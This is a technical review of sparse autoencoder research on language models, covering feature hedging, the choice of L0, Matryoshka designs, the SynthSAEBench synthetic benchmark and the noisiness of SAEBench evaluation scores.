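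Chanin and colleagues trained each SAE for the study on 250 million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, then added 64 latents and trained for another 250 million. Most of the SAEs read layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Others read Llama 3.2 1B, mainly at layer 7, to check the result on a second model. The results come as plots:

| What varied | Range | Hedging degree |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 128 to 65,536 | Far higher at 4,096 latents and below; still above zero at 65,536 |
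| L0 | About 5 to 200 | Somewhat higher at very low L0 in BatchTopK SAEs |
| Layer | Across the depth of the model | No large effect |
| Design | L1 and BatchTopK | Higher in BatchTopK |
| Number of new latents | Values on either side of 250 | Rises until about 250 |

The difference between the two designs fits the toy model, where an L1 penalty can remove some positive mixtures.

In an earlier experiment, Chanin and colleagues grew a single Gemma SAE from 64 to 512 latents in steps of 64. About 40% to 50% of the change in the old decoder directions lay in the space of the new latents, compared with about 2% for a random space of the same size. The share in the new latents' space fell as the SAE grew.

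The trend with width is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test always adds 64 latents and averages over all the old ones. Suppose each new latent takes over a feature that ten old latents had mixed in. The 64 new latents could then affect every latent in a dictionary of 128, but at most 640 in a dictionary of 65,536, or about 1%. The average effect would fall steeply even if the mixtures were equally strong in both dictionaries. Adding latents in proportion to the width would avoid this problem.

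Random directions are also a weak baseline. Language-model activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both the new latents and the shifts in the old ones probably lie more along those directions. The new latents would then overlap with the shifts more than random directions do, even without hedging. A stricter control would replace the random directions with 64 existing latents that fire about as often as the new ones.

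One case shows the predicted mechanism more directly. Chanin and colleagues added one latent to an L1 SAE with 8,192 latents, and it learned to fire on links to CSS files, which set the style of a web page. Of the old latents, latent 3094 lost the largest component of the new latent's direction. It tracks "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links. Because "rel" also appears in links to other kinds of file, it looks like the parent feature and the CSS link like its child. But this is the strongest shift in one dictionary, so we can't infer from it how common such pairs are.

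### Indirect signs of hedging

The decoder bias is an easier check because measuring it requires no retraining. In the toy model, the bias picks up features that have no latent, so it should shrink as a dictionary widens. In the growing Gemma SAE, it shrank at first but began to grow again at a width of roughly 2,000 to 4,000. Chanin and colleagues found that wider Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 generally have a smaller bias. But SAEs with a low L0 also have a much smaller one, and they could not explain why. The bias is therefore poor evidence about hedging in Gemma Scope.

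They also tried to remove hedging by changing the loss. Partway through training, they replaced the squared error with its square root, a method they call snap loss. In the 30% and 10% example, the average unsquared error is 0.10 for a latent that matches the parent and rises steadily to 0.21 for an equal mixture, so the correct latent has the lowest loss. Snap loss recovered the correct features in small toy models, but it made no clear difference to any benchmark score in language-model SAEs with about 32,000 latents.

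That null result could mean these SAEs have little hedging, or too much for snap loss to remove. The method also failed in a toy model with 20 features and 5 latents when the features without latents fired on 15% of samples instead of 10%. It failed again when a parent feature always fired with at least one of its 14 children.

Hedging in Gemma gets the second grade for narrow dictionaries, where the shifts are large and the dictionaries were trained for the study. At the widths in Gemma Scope, about 16,000 latents and above, the weak baseline could explain some or all of the remaining effect. A researcher could test a public dictionary directly by adding latents to a Gemma Scope SAE and training it further alongside an unchanged copy. None of these experiments covers GPT-2.

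### Too few active latents

Even an SAE with a latent for every feature can mix features together if it can't fire enough latents at once. Suppose ten features are present on a token and the SAE may fire only five latents. The other five features go unrepresented, and the SAE can lower its error by mixing them into the active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, treat this as another form of hedging, caused by limited L0 rather than limited width.

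An earlier post, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, shows the effect with 20 planted features, of which about five fire on each sample. The other 19 are more likely to fire when feature 0 does. An SAE with an L0 of 5 recovered all 20 features. With an L0 of 4, the SAE had no separate latent for feature 0 and mixed that feature into all the other latents. With an L0 of 6 the latents were slightly wrong, and with an L0 of 8 most were badly wrong, but neither SAE systematically mixed correlated features. When L0 is too high, an SAE can reconstruct the data perfectly in several ways, and training can settle on a wrong one.

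Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether the mixtures follow the correlations. They used five features, with two active on average, and correlated feature 0 with each of the other four. They started the SAE at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each mixed in some of feature 0, with the same sign as the correlation. They did not mix in each other's features, and there was no mixing when the features were uncorrelated.

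The larger toy model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with randomly generated correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every feature. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures of features, but many were correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, most of all those for common features.

Learning mixed features instead of the correct ones gave the SAE limited to five active latents a lower reconstruction error. Its squared error on 100,000 samples was 2.73, which is 44% lower than the 4.88 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured for the correct dictionary with the same limit.

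They also prove that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum when L0 is too low. As in the one-latent case, a slight lean towards an unrepresented feature improves reconstruction in proportion to the lean and worsens it in proportion to the lean's square. The proof covers a tied TopK SAE without biases, where mixing only requires features to occur together, even by chance. The trained SAEs showed no mixing when features were uncorrelated, probably because their decoder bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature.

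This undermines a common way of comparing SAE designs, in which researchers plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower curve. Below the true L0, they would prefer a dictionary that mixes features over a perfect one.

The damage is also hard to undo. When the researchers raised L0 gradually from 2 to 11 during training, the SAE still ended up with many wrong features. Lowering it from 20 to 11 worked well.

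### Finding the right L0 without known features

In a language model, nobody knows how many features are active on a token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a substitute that needs only the decoder. It is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions:

c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j

If two latents both contain some of the same third feature, their directions become more similar. Suppose latent i has a cosine of γᵢ with that feature and latent j has one of γⱼ. If the features are at right angles, the two latents have a cosine of γᵢγⱼ with each other. With γ at 0.2 for both, that is 0.04, compared with an average of about 0.017 for random pairs in Gemma 2 2B. When mixing is widespread, c should rise. (Bussmann and colleagues use a related measure for composed latents, but it counts only each latent's closest neighbour.)

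In the 50-feature toy model, c was lowest at the true L0 of 11. This was still roughly true when the model had only 40 dimensions, which forced the features' directions to overlap.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at many L0 values, with three seeds per value. They also measured how well a probe limited to 16 latents could detect labelled properties in more than 100 data sets.

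| Model and layer | Shape of c | Best probing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 7 | Clear minimum; rises sharply below about 200 | Near 200 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | Rises sharply below about 200; long shallow stretch above it, which contains the minimum | Near 200 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Minimum near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU | Just above the sharp rise |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate the right L0 from the "elbow", the point just before the sharp rise. They also surveyed public SAEs on Neuronpedia with a known L0 and found that most had an L0 below 100. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

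This criticism also applies to Gemma Scope 2, the newest Gemma suite, because McDougall and colleagues set no L0 target above 150 for its single-layer SAEs. The original Gemma Scope has a wider range, with L0 values of up to 445 at layer 12.

### How far the estimate of 200 can be trusted

The rise in c at low L0 is clear in both models, but the exact figure of 200 is much less certain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some of the curves have broad minima, and recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong. At layer 5 of Gemma, the minimum lies somewhere in the shallow stretch of the curve, so they rely on the elbow instead. Their report that c is often flat from the right L0 upwards partly justifies this, but the main toy-model result concerns the minimum.

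There may also be no single right L0. At layer 12, an SAE with an L0 of 750 seemed to have some cleaner latents and some more mixed ones than an SAE with an L0 of 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this L0 is too high for some latents and too low for others. The separate thresholds in JumpReLU SAEs may be why they did better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0.

The right L0 also depends on width. When an SAE had 25 latents for the 50 planted features, the best L0 was about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features were active on average. By the same reasoning, a Gemma SAE with 16,000 latents should need a lower L0 than one with 32,768. The survey covers SAEs for different models, layers and widths, so a single threshold isn't enough to determine how many of them are too sparse. This study includes no curve for GPT-2.

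The match with probing is useful because it doesn't rely on decoder geometry, but probing has limits. Chanin audited the same collection of probing tasks on four similar Matryoshka SAEs, each trained with three seeds. When probes could use 16 latents, a different SAE scored best for each seed. Probing can probably distinguish an L0 of 10 from one of 200, but perhaps not 150 from 250. Probes with 16 latents may also score better at a higher L0 simply because more active latents carry more information.

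Tests of single latents suggest lower L0 values. In the absorption study, Gemma Scope's latents for first letters worked best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model, which includes layers 5 and 12. The best L0 for one labelled property can therefore be far from the best for a broad set of properties. This doesn't refute the estimate, because the SAEs and tasks differ.

Another difficulty is that the correct dictionary might not have the lowest c. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. Each of the 10,000 words is a known feature, and the correlations between them are realistic. The networks often stored related words in similar directions, because "December" then helps to reconstruct "Christmas". They did this most under strong compression or with weight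 decay, a common training penalty on large weights.

If Gemma stores related features in similar directions, an accurate dictionary will have similar directions too. An SAE that makes them less similar could therefore get a lower c while being less accurate. This could shift the minimum of c, but it doesn't easily explain why c rises sharply at low L0, because Gemma's features are the same whichever SAE we use.

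However, absorption and composed latents could also explain the rise. Both add shared directions to many latents, and both should become more common as L0 falls. For example, if hundreds of word latents absorb the direction for "starts with S", they become more similar to one another. Absorption adds only positive amounts of the general feature, whereas hedging also subtracts negatively correlated features. Separating positive from negative cosines might therefore help identify the cause, but c combines them by taking absolute values.

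The claim is therefore strongest for very sparse SAEs. At the Gemma 2 layers in the study, an L0 of 10 is very probably too low for a dictionary with 32,768 latents, but it's unclear from the evidence whether 100 or 150 is too. The result gets the third grade as evidence for mixtures of correlated features, because the symptom has other possible causes. Raising L0 should help whatever the cause. In a comment on *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, one of its authors argues that getting L0 right involves no trade-off with absorption, whereas widening the dictionary does.

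### Why Matryoshka SAEs exchange absorption for hedging

A Matryoshka SAE adds up the losses of nested portions of its dictionary:

L = Σₘ βₘ(‖a − âₘ‖² + λSₘ)

Here âₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, Sₘ is their sparsity penalty, and βₘ is the weight on that portion's loss. In the standard design, every βₘ is 1.

This loss penalizes absorption. Suppose an inner portion contains a latent for a parent feature but none for its child. If the parent latent doesn't fire when the child is present, the inner portion can't reconstruct those samples. But like the single-latent SAE, the inner portion has a latent for only one of two correlated features, so its error falls if the parent latent's direction includes some of the child's.

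Two studies of nearly the same toy model found a benefit and a drawback of the Matryoshka design. The model has 20 features, including three parents with three children each. Bussmann and colleagues examined when the latents fire. In an ordinary SAE, the parent latents stopped firing when a child was present, and the Matryoshka design prevented this. Chanin and colleagues repeated the experiment with nested portions of 3, 12 and 20 latents and examined the latents' directions. Each of the three innermost latents tracked a parent, but its direction also included those of the parent's children.

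Absorption subtracts the child from the parent latent's encoder and hedging adds it, so Chanin and colleagues tried to cancel one with the other by adjusting the inner weight βₘ. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. When the children fired on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's occurrences, no single weight worked for all three. At the best value, 0.17, the parent latent still showed slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging with the most common one.

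They then trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with five portions from 128 to 32,768 latents and ten seeds per setting. The outermost portion had a weight of 1, and each inner portion's weight was a fixed fraction of the weight of the portion around it. SAEs with a fraction of about 0.75, which gives the innermost portion a weight of 0.32, did better on sparse probing and feature splitting than ordinary SAEs or standard Matryoshka SAEs, and also kept absorption low.

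We would expect an optimum between the two extremes if the inner portions hedge. But the study's hedging degrees are for L1 and BatchTopK SAEs, so the increase in hedging for Matryoshka SAEs trained on Gemma is inferred from benchmark scores and the toy model. That increase gets the third grade, while the reduction in absorption was measured directly. A direct test of the inference would be to extend only the innermost portion of a Matryoshka SAE and check whether its latents shift more than those of an ordinary SAE of the same total width. Gemma Scope 2 would be a natural place to try this because it uses Matryoshka training.

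## Planting thousands of features to check the toy results

Most of the toy models described so far have no more than 50 features, and each adds one complication, such as a parent feature or a correlation. This makes the cause of a failure easy to see, but it doesn't show how much the failure matters when all the complications occur together. The four-feature model, for example, leaves out overlap. With thousands of features, a failure could become negligible, or two failures could partly cancel each other, as absorption and hedging can in a Matryoshka SAE.

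*SynthSAEBench*, the 2026 benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, combines overlap, hierarchy and correlation in one large model. It also gives researchers a common test. Nearly every paper on a new SAE design includes its own synthetic experiment, so the results are hard to compare.

### How the benchmark makes an activation

The model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the same number of dimensions as GPT-2 small. It builds each activation in four steps:

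1. Draw a random number for every feature. A feature fires if its number passes a threshold set by its firing rate. The rates follow a Zipf-like law, in which a few features are common and most are rare, and range from 40% down to 0.05%. The random numbers are weakly correlated, typically by about 0.05 in either direction.
2. Apply the hierarchy. There are 128 trees, each with one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can fire only if its parent does, and only one child of the same parent can fire at a time. The trees contain 10,880 features, and the other 5,504 stand alone.
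3. Give each active feature a strength, which averages between 4 and 5. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.
4. Add up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant offset.

About 34 features fire on an average sample. The feature directions start out random, and a short optimisation pushes them apart, but the average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is still about 0.15, ignoring sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap roughly this much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

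They recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter as many as there are features, because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE has latents. Most features can't have their own latent, so the test includes the conditions for hedging. Chanin assumes the SAEs learn roughly the 4,096 most common features, about 25 of which fire at a time.

### Scoring directions and firing separately

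The benchmark has two main scores. One is the direction match, which the paper calls the mean correlation coefficient. It pairs each latent with a different planted feature to maximize total similarity, then averages the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. A random direction has a similarity of about 0.15 with its closest feature, so even a dictionary of random directions scores above zero.

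The firing score treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to its decoder direction and averages the latents' F1 scores over the dictionary.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each design on 200 million samples with five random seeds. These are the averages at an L0 of 25:

| Design | Firing F1 | Direction match | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
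| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| L1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

The Matryoshka SAEs have the best latents but reconstruct the activations slightly worse than BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. The matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct best but have the lowest F1. The standard deviation of F1 across seeds is below 0.005 for every design, so chance doesn't explain these gaps.

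The size of Matryoshka's advantage depends on L0. At an L0 of 20, F1 rises to 0.82 for BatchTopK and JumpReLU but falls to 0.86 for Matryoshka, partly because some Matryoshka latents die. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the improvement in the other two designs to absorption. With absorption, the SAE needs fewer than 25 active latents, and a higher limit makes it activate unnecessary ones.

Hedging also seems to occur in the larger model. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlations stronger, most designs explained more variance, but their F1 fell. The effect was small, probably because overlap and the trees matter more. The two scores don't show how much of the remaining error comes from each failure. Since the trees are known, a researcher could measure absorption directly by counting how often a parent's latent doesn't fire when a child is active.

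### The gap between SAEs and probes

Supervised probes did much better than any of these SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used labelled activations to train one probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, and the probes had an average F1 of 0.974. A probe and an ordinary SAE latent both detect a feature by comparing a weighted sum of the activation's entries with a threshold. So there are weights that detect the planted features well, but training the SAEs didn't produce them.

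Later training methods closed this gap without labels. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, propose and test changes to the Matryoshka SAE in a loop. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day. The changes included lowering L0 gradually during training and adding a step that refines the encoder's first estimate. In the comments, another researcher reported an F1 of 0.989 after removing active latents that contributed little to the reconstruction, so the probe score is not an upper limit.

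The improved SAE's direction match rose only from 0.78 to 0.84. To find out how high it could go, Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 directions on the features' true firings. Even then, the match was only about 0.87. Hedging can explain this. Suppose a latent fires exactly when a parent feature does, and four child features without latents each fire alongside the parent a fifth of the time it fires. If all the features are equally strong and at right angles, adding 0.2 of each child's direction to the parent's minimizes reconstruction error. The resulting direction has a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the parent's.

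In the one-latent toy model, hedging tilted the encoder and the decoder together. Here, latents can fire at almost exactly the right times while their decoder directions include parts of other features. Chanin had expected hedging to prevent such accurate firing. If the same happens in Gemma, a latent could be reliable for detecting a property but imprecise for changing the model's behaviour.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found evidence of a probing gap in language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, they compared probes trained on SAE latents with standard methods under four difficult conditions: little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. The SAE probes sometimes did better on individual data sets, but adding them to a combination of standard methods didn't consistently improve the results.

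This gap differs somewhat from the one in the benchmark. Kantamneni and colleagues look for properties that people have labelled. A language model may not store these as single features, and an SAE may lack latents for some of them. The benchmark measures only whether each latent fires at the right times for a feature that is known to exist.

### Matching pursuit and overlap noise

An ordinary encoder calculates all its latents at once. A matching pursuit SAE selects them one at a time:

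1. Start with the whole activation as the remainder.
2. Pick the latent whose direction has the largest projection onto the remainder.
3. Subtract that latent's contribution.
4. Repeat until the SAE has used its allowance of latents.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced this design to recover hierarchical features that ordinary SAEs miss. The paper doesn't present it as a better general-purpose SAE, and it warns that choosing one latent at a time may work badly when noise is high.

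Overlap between features produces this kind of noise. Suppose two features with a cosine similarity of 0.3 are both active with a strength of 1, and the SAE has a correct latent for each. The first latent has a strength of 1.3, because its projection also picks up part of the second feature. After the SAE subtracts the first latent's contribution, the second latent has a strength of 0.91. Subtracting that contribution too leaves a remainder of −0.3 times the first direction plus 0.09 times the second. If the SAE has latents left to use, it will fire whichever one best fits this remainder, which improves reconstruction even though that latent's feature is absent.

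Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect of overlap by placing the same number of features in spaces of 256 to 1,536 dimensions. In smaller spaces, where the features overlap more, matching pursuit SAEs explained more variance but had worse F1 and direction match, while the other designs explained less variance. Matching pursuit SAEs were therefore using the overlap to improve reconstruction without learning the features. Similarly, in Claude's experiments, too many refinement steps raised explained variance but made the latents track the planted features less well.

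Chanin had already trained matching pursuit SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B (*Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, 2025). They had about 32,000 latents and L0 values of about 85 and 265, and Chanin compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs of the same width and L0. The matching pursuit SAEs again had the best reconstruction, but they did worse on probing with 1 or 16 latents and had much higher absorption scores. They also took about 24 hours to train, compared with about two for an ordinary SAE.

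This comparison covers one layer and a few SAEs, and Chanin doesn't consider it rigorous. The absorption result is particularly uncertain because the projection score can include small contributions from unrelated latents. An encoder that fires latents to fit remainders might produce more of these contributions without absorbing anything.

### A harder test with lower recovery

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, reports much worse results from an experiment with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. In the more realistic of the experiment's two versions, firing rates vary by a factor of about 20,000. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%, although all four reconstructed the data about equally well. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

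Much of the difference from SynthSAEBench could come from the data and the scoring:

| | SynthSAEBench | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the closest other feature | About 0.15 | Roughly 0.35 |
| Features active at a time | 34 | 20 |
| Interference, relative to a feature's strength | About 0.21 | About 0.45 |
| Rarest possible feature | Once in 2,000 samples | Once in about 316,000 |
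| Relations between features | Trees and weak correlations | None |
| Latents | A quarter of the number of features | Equal to the number of features |
| Recovery score | Average similarity of 4,096 matched pairs | Share of all 3,200 features recovered |

The 0.35 figure is an estimate. Cosine similarities between random directions in n dimensions are approximately normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, or 0.1 in 100 dimensions. The largest of 3,200 such values, ignoring sign, is typically about 3.6 standard deviations from zero. The same calculation gives about 0.15 for SynthSAEBench.

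Interference is the error in reading a feature along its own direction while other features are active. If m features of similar strength are active, the interference is about √(m/n) of that strength. It is more than twice as large in Korznikov and colleagues' data, which makes it harder to tell whether a feature is present.

Recovery is also harder because about half of the features in their data fire less often than the rarest feature in SynthSAEBench. Their score also counts every feature, whereas the SynthSAEBench scores cover only as many features as there are latents. If all the recovered features were among the most common quarter, an overall recovery rate of 7% to 9% would mean a rate of 28% to 36% within that quarter.

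However, differences in data and scoring can't fully explain the conflicting results, because Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four designs on SynthSAEBench. With k set to 20, each feature's highest similarity with any latent averaged 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Matryoshka came last, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it best on the same data at an L0 of 25. The two studies used different scores and L0 values, but their training settings probably matter too.

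Some of these SAEs seem to have trained badly, judging by their reconstruction. TopK explained 90% of the variance and BatchTopK only 80%. BatchTopK has the looser sparsity limit, so a well-trained BatchTopK SAE should reconstruct about as well as TopK or better. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* found it consistently reconstructs better on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. Korznikov and colleagues instead attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. But TopK showed no comparable advantage when they trained SAEs on Gemma, and they suspect its success comes from the simplified data.

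It isn't clear which data set is closer to Gemma, so neither recovery rate can serve as an estimate for it. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, it would take more than 10⁶⁰ random directions to reach a closest-neighbour similarity of 0.35. But trained networks don't place features at random, and the word-compression experiments by Prieto and colleagues suggest that related features can lie much closer together. Interference also depends on how many features are active. If about 200 are active in Gemma, as the decoder-similarity test suggested, interference would be about 0.29, which is between the values for the two data sets.

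### Whether matching patterns validate the benchmark

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five patterns that researchers had already seen in language-model SAEs and that also appear in SynthSAEBench. They conclude that results on the benchmark transfer to real SAEs. Each of these patterns, however, could have other causes:

| Pattern in both settings | Evidence from language models | Another possible cause |
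|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAEs have better latents but worse reconstruction | Karvonen and colleagues saw this on their benchmark | Making the inner portions work alone limits reconstruction on almost any data |
| Matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but have worse latents | *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, for Gemma 2 2B | Absorption |
| Probes beat SAEs | Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent benefit from SAE probes | Probes learn from labels, and a labelled property may not be one feature |
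| Raising L0 improves recall but lowers precision | Chanin and colleagues, for first-letter latents in Gemma Scope | Almost any detector behaves this way when it fires more often |
| JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform similarly | *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, for reconstruction only | Both designs apply a threshold to the same kind of encoder |

Chanin has proposed two explanations for good reconstruction with bad latents. The 2025 post suggests that matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct Gemma's activations well because they absorb more, while the 2026 benchmark points to overlap noise. Both could be true. Overlap is easy to vary in synthetic data, but nobody can vary it in Gemma without changing other things too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also showed, in a 50-feature model, that a low L0 can produce the same pattern.

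We also learn little about which synthetic settings are realistic by finding the same patterns in Gemma, because very different settings can produce the same main ranking of SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, firing rates, feature strengths and depth of the trees, and this ranking hardly changed. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents and matching pursuit SAEs the best reconstruction. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one choice of settings.

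A pattern that changes with the settings would be more informative. For example, L1 SAEs matched the feature directions better than any other design when feature strengths varied widely. Checking this in Gemma would require knowing its features. Removing the trees would show whether the Matryoshka advantage depends on hierarchy, but the published variant only makes them deeper.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also defend the benchmark as a minimum test. Every planted feature is a direction, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails here is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument works even if the benchmark differs from Gemma, as long as Gemma is at least as hard. That is uncertain, since Gemma's features could overlap less or have relations that make them easier to separate. SAEs can fail on the benchmark even though every feature in it is a direction, so their failures on Gemma aren't enough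 to reject the linear representation hypothesis.

The best test of transfer is to improve an SAE on the benchmark and then try the same changes on a language model. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin reports an early attempt with one of Claude's changes, the encoder refinement. It seemed to break on language models at the strength that worked best on the benchmark, and at lower strengths any effect was hard to distinguish from noise. Chanin suspects that Claude fitted its changes too closely to this one synthetic model, and planned to test them on a range of others. Properly testing a single change on a language model can cost over $1,000 in computing, because a clear result takes several seeds and L0 values.

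## Separating a failure from noise and chance

Language-model experiments need several seeds because two SAEs can get different scores by chance. The test itself may give a different score each time, and retraining an SAE produces a somewhat different dictionary. A large dictionary also contains latents that match a human label by coincidence. Finally, an SAE can pick up patterns in the text that the language model never learned. A replication can rule out these explanations with four controls:

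1. Rerun the metric on the same SAE.
2. Retrain the SAE with new random seeds.
3. Compare it with a dictionary of random directions.
4. Compare it with an SAE trained on a language model that has random weights.

### The scores in SAEBench

SAEBench, the set of tests from Karvonen and colleagues, includes measures of reconstruction, absorption and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). It also has six scores for general quality:

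- Sparse probing trains a probe on a few latents to detect labelled properties, using five data sets.
- sae-probes, a later addition, does the same with 113 data sets and tunes each probe more carefully.
- Automated interpretability has one language model describe a latent and another predict from the description where it fires.
- RAVEL edits one attribute of an entity, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that its other attributes stay the same.
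- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a probe for one attribute, such as profession, that has learned to rely on another, such as gender. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to the probe for one profession and checks that the probes for other professions still work.

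Chanin audited these six in May 2026. The audit did not cover the absorption score, so we can't use it to judge how noisy that score is.

### Rerunning the metric

Chanin ran each test five times on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The SAE was the same each time, so all the variation came from the test. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single-run scores have to differ by about

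2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

before we can call the difference reliable at the 95% level. The √2 is there because both scores are noisy. The 2.78 comes from the t distribution, and is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

| Score | Average for the Gemma SAE | Smallest reliable difference, Gemma | Smallest reliable difference, GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
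| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 | No data set |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.024 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 | 0.24 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.012 |

The values in the GPT-2 column and the TPP row are approximate because they were calculated by applying the formula to Chanin's rounded standard deviations. The GPT-2 SAE has about 32,000 latents and takes its input from layer 6. Its average SCR score with 500 latents removed is 0.22, which is less than the smallest reliable difference. The average TPP score on Gemma with 10 latents removed is also less than its smallest reliable difference, so a single run of either test is nearly useless for comparing SAEs.

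### A worked example

Suppose two Gemma SAEs score 0.722 and 0.750 on sparse probing with one latent. The gap of 0.028 is below the table's threshold of 0.035, so noise in the test could explain it. On sae-probes, the same gap would be seven times its threshold.

Rerunning the test makes it more sensitive. With n runs per SAE, the threshold is t × s × √(2/n), where t now depends on the total number of runs. For three runs each, the threshold is about 2.27 × s. Chanin gives roughly 1.6 × s, which doesn't follow from the formula in the audit. With s at 0.009, the threshold falls to 0.020. If the averages still differ by 0.028, the difference between these two SAEs is probably real.

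A score gap of 0.028 between the two SAEs doesn't show that one design is better, because each design was trained only once. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the same kind of score had a standard deviation of 0.026 across three seeds of one BatchTopK design. With that much variation, a researcher using three seeds per design could detect only gaps of about 0.059 or larger, and would need about eight seeds per design to detect a gap of 0.028.

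### Scores that favour the wrong SAE

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them repeatedly during training. Most scores rose, but TPP fell in all four SAEs with 50 or more latents removed, and SCR fell in both BatchTopK SAEs even at its standard setting of 10 latents.

A score can fall even if the metric is sound, because training can make an SAE worse in some respects. For example, absorption increased when Karvonen and colleagues improved the training of their ReLU SAEs. To find out whether TPP and SCR are at fault, we need SAEs whose quality we know.

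Chanin adapted three tests to SynthSAEBench and applied them to 35 SAEs trained on its planted features. On SCR, 11 of these SAEs scored higher than an artificial SAE that represented the planted features perfectly. With 500 latents removed, SCR scores had a rank correlation of −0.64 with how well the decoder matched the planted directions, so SAEs that matched them better tended to score lower. For TPP at its standard setting, the correlation was −0.03.

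Sparse probing did much better, with correlations of 0.49 for single features and 0.87 for combinations when the probe could use 16 latents. It was less useful for telling good SAEs apart, because nearly all of them detected single features with over 99% accuracy. Automated interpretability requires real text and RAVEL requires a real language model, so neither can be checked this way.

Another control damages a real SAE on purpose. Chanin took a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and either shuffled its decoder directions or replaced all its weights with random ones, keeping L0 the same. These scores come from a shortened version of the tests:

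| SAE | Sparse probing, 5 latents | Interpretability | SCR | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.208 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | −0.002 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | −0.002 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder ruins the SAE's reconstructions but has no effect on its probing or interpretability scores, because both tests depend only on when latents fire. Neither test can detect a latent with the wrong decoder direction. The random SAE also scores well above the 0.5 expected from guessing in a balanced yes-or-no task, so a probing accuracy of 0.74 is no evidence that an SAE has learned anything.

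### Retraining with new seeds

Chanin's audit compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs on 34 scores. The differences between versions were clearly distinguishable from the variation between seeds and checkpoints on only seven of them. Four of the seven were basic measures such as reconstruction error, two were sae-probes scores, and one was from RAVEL.

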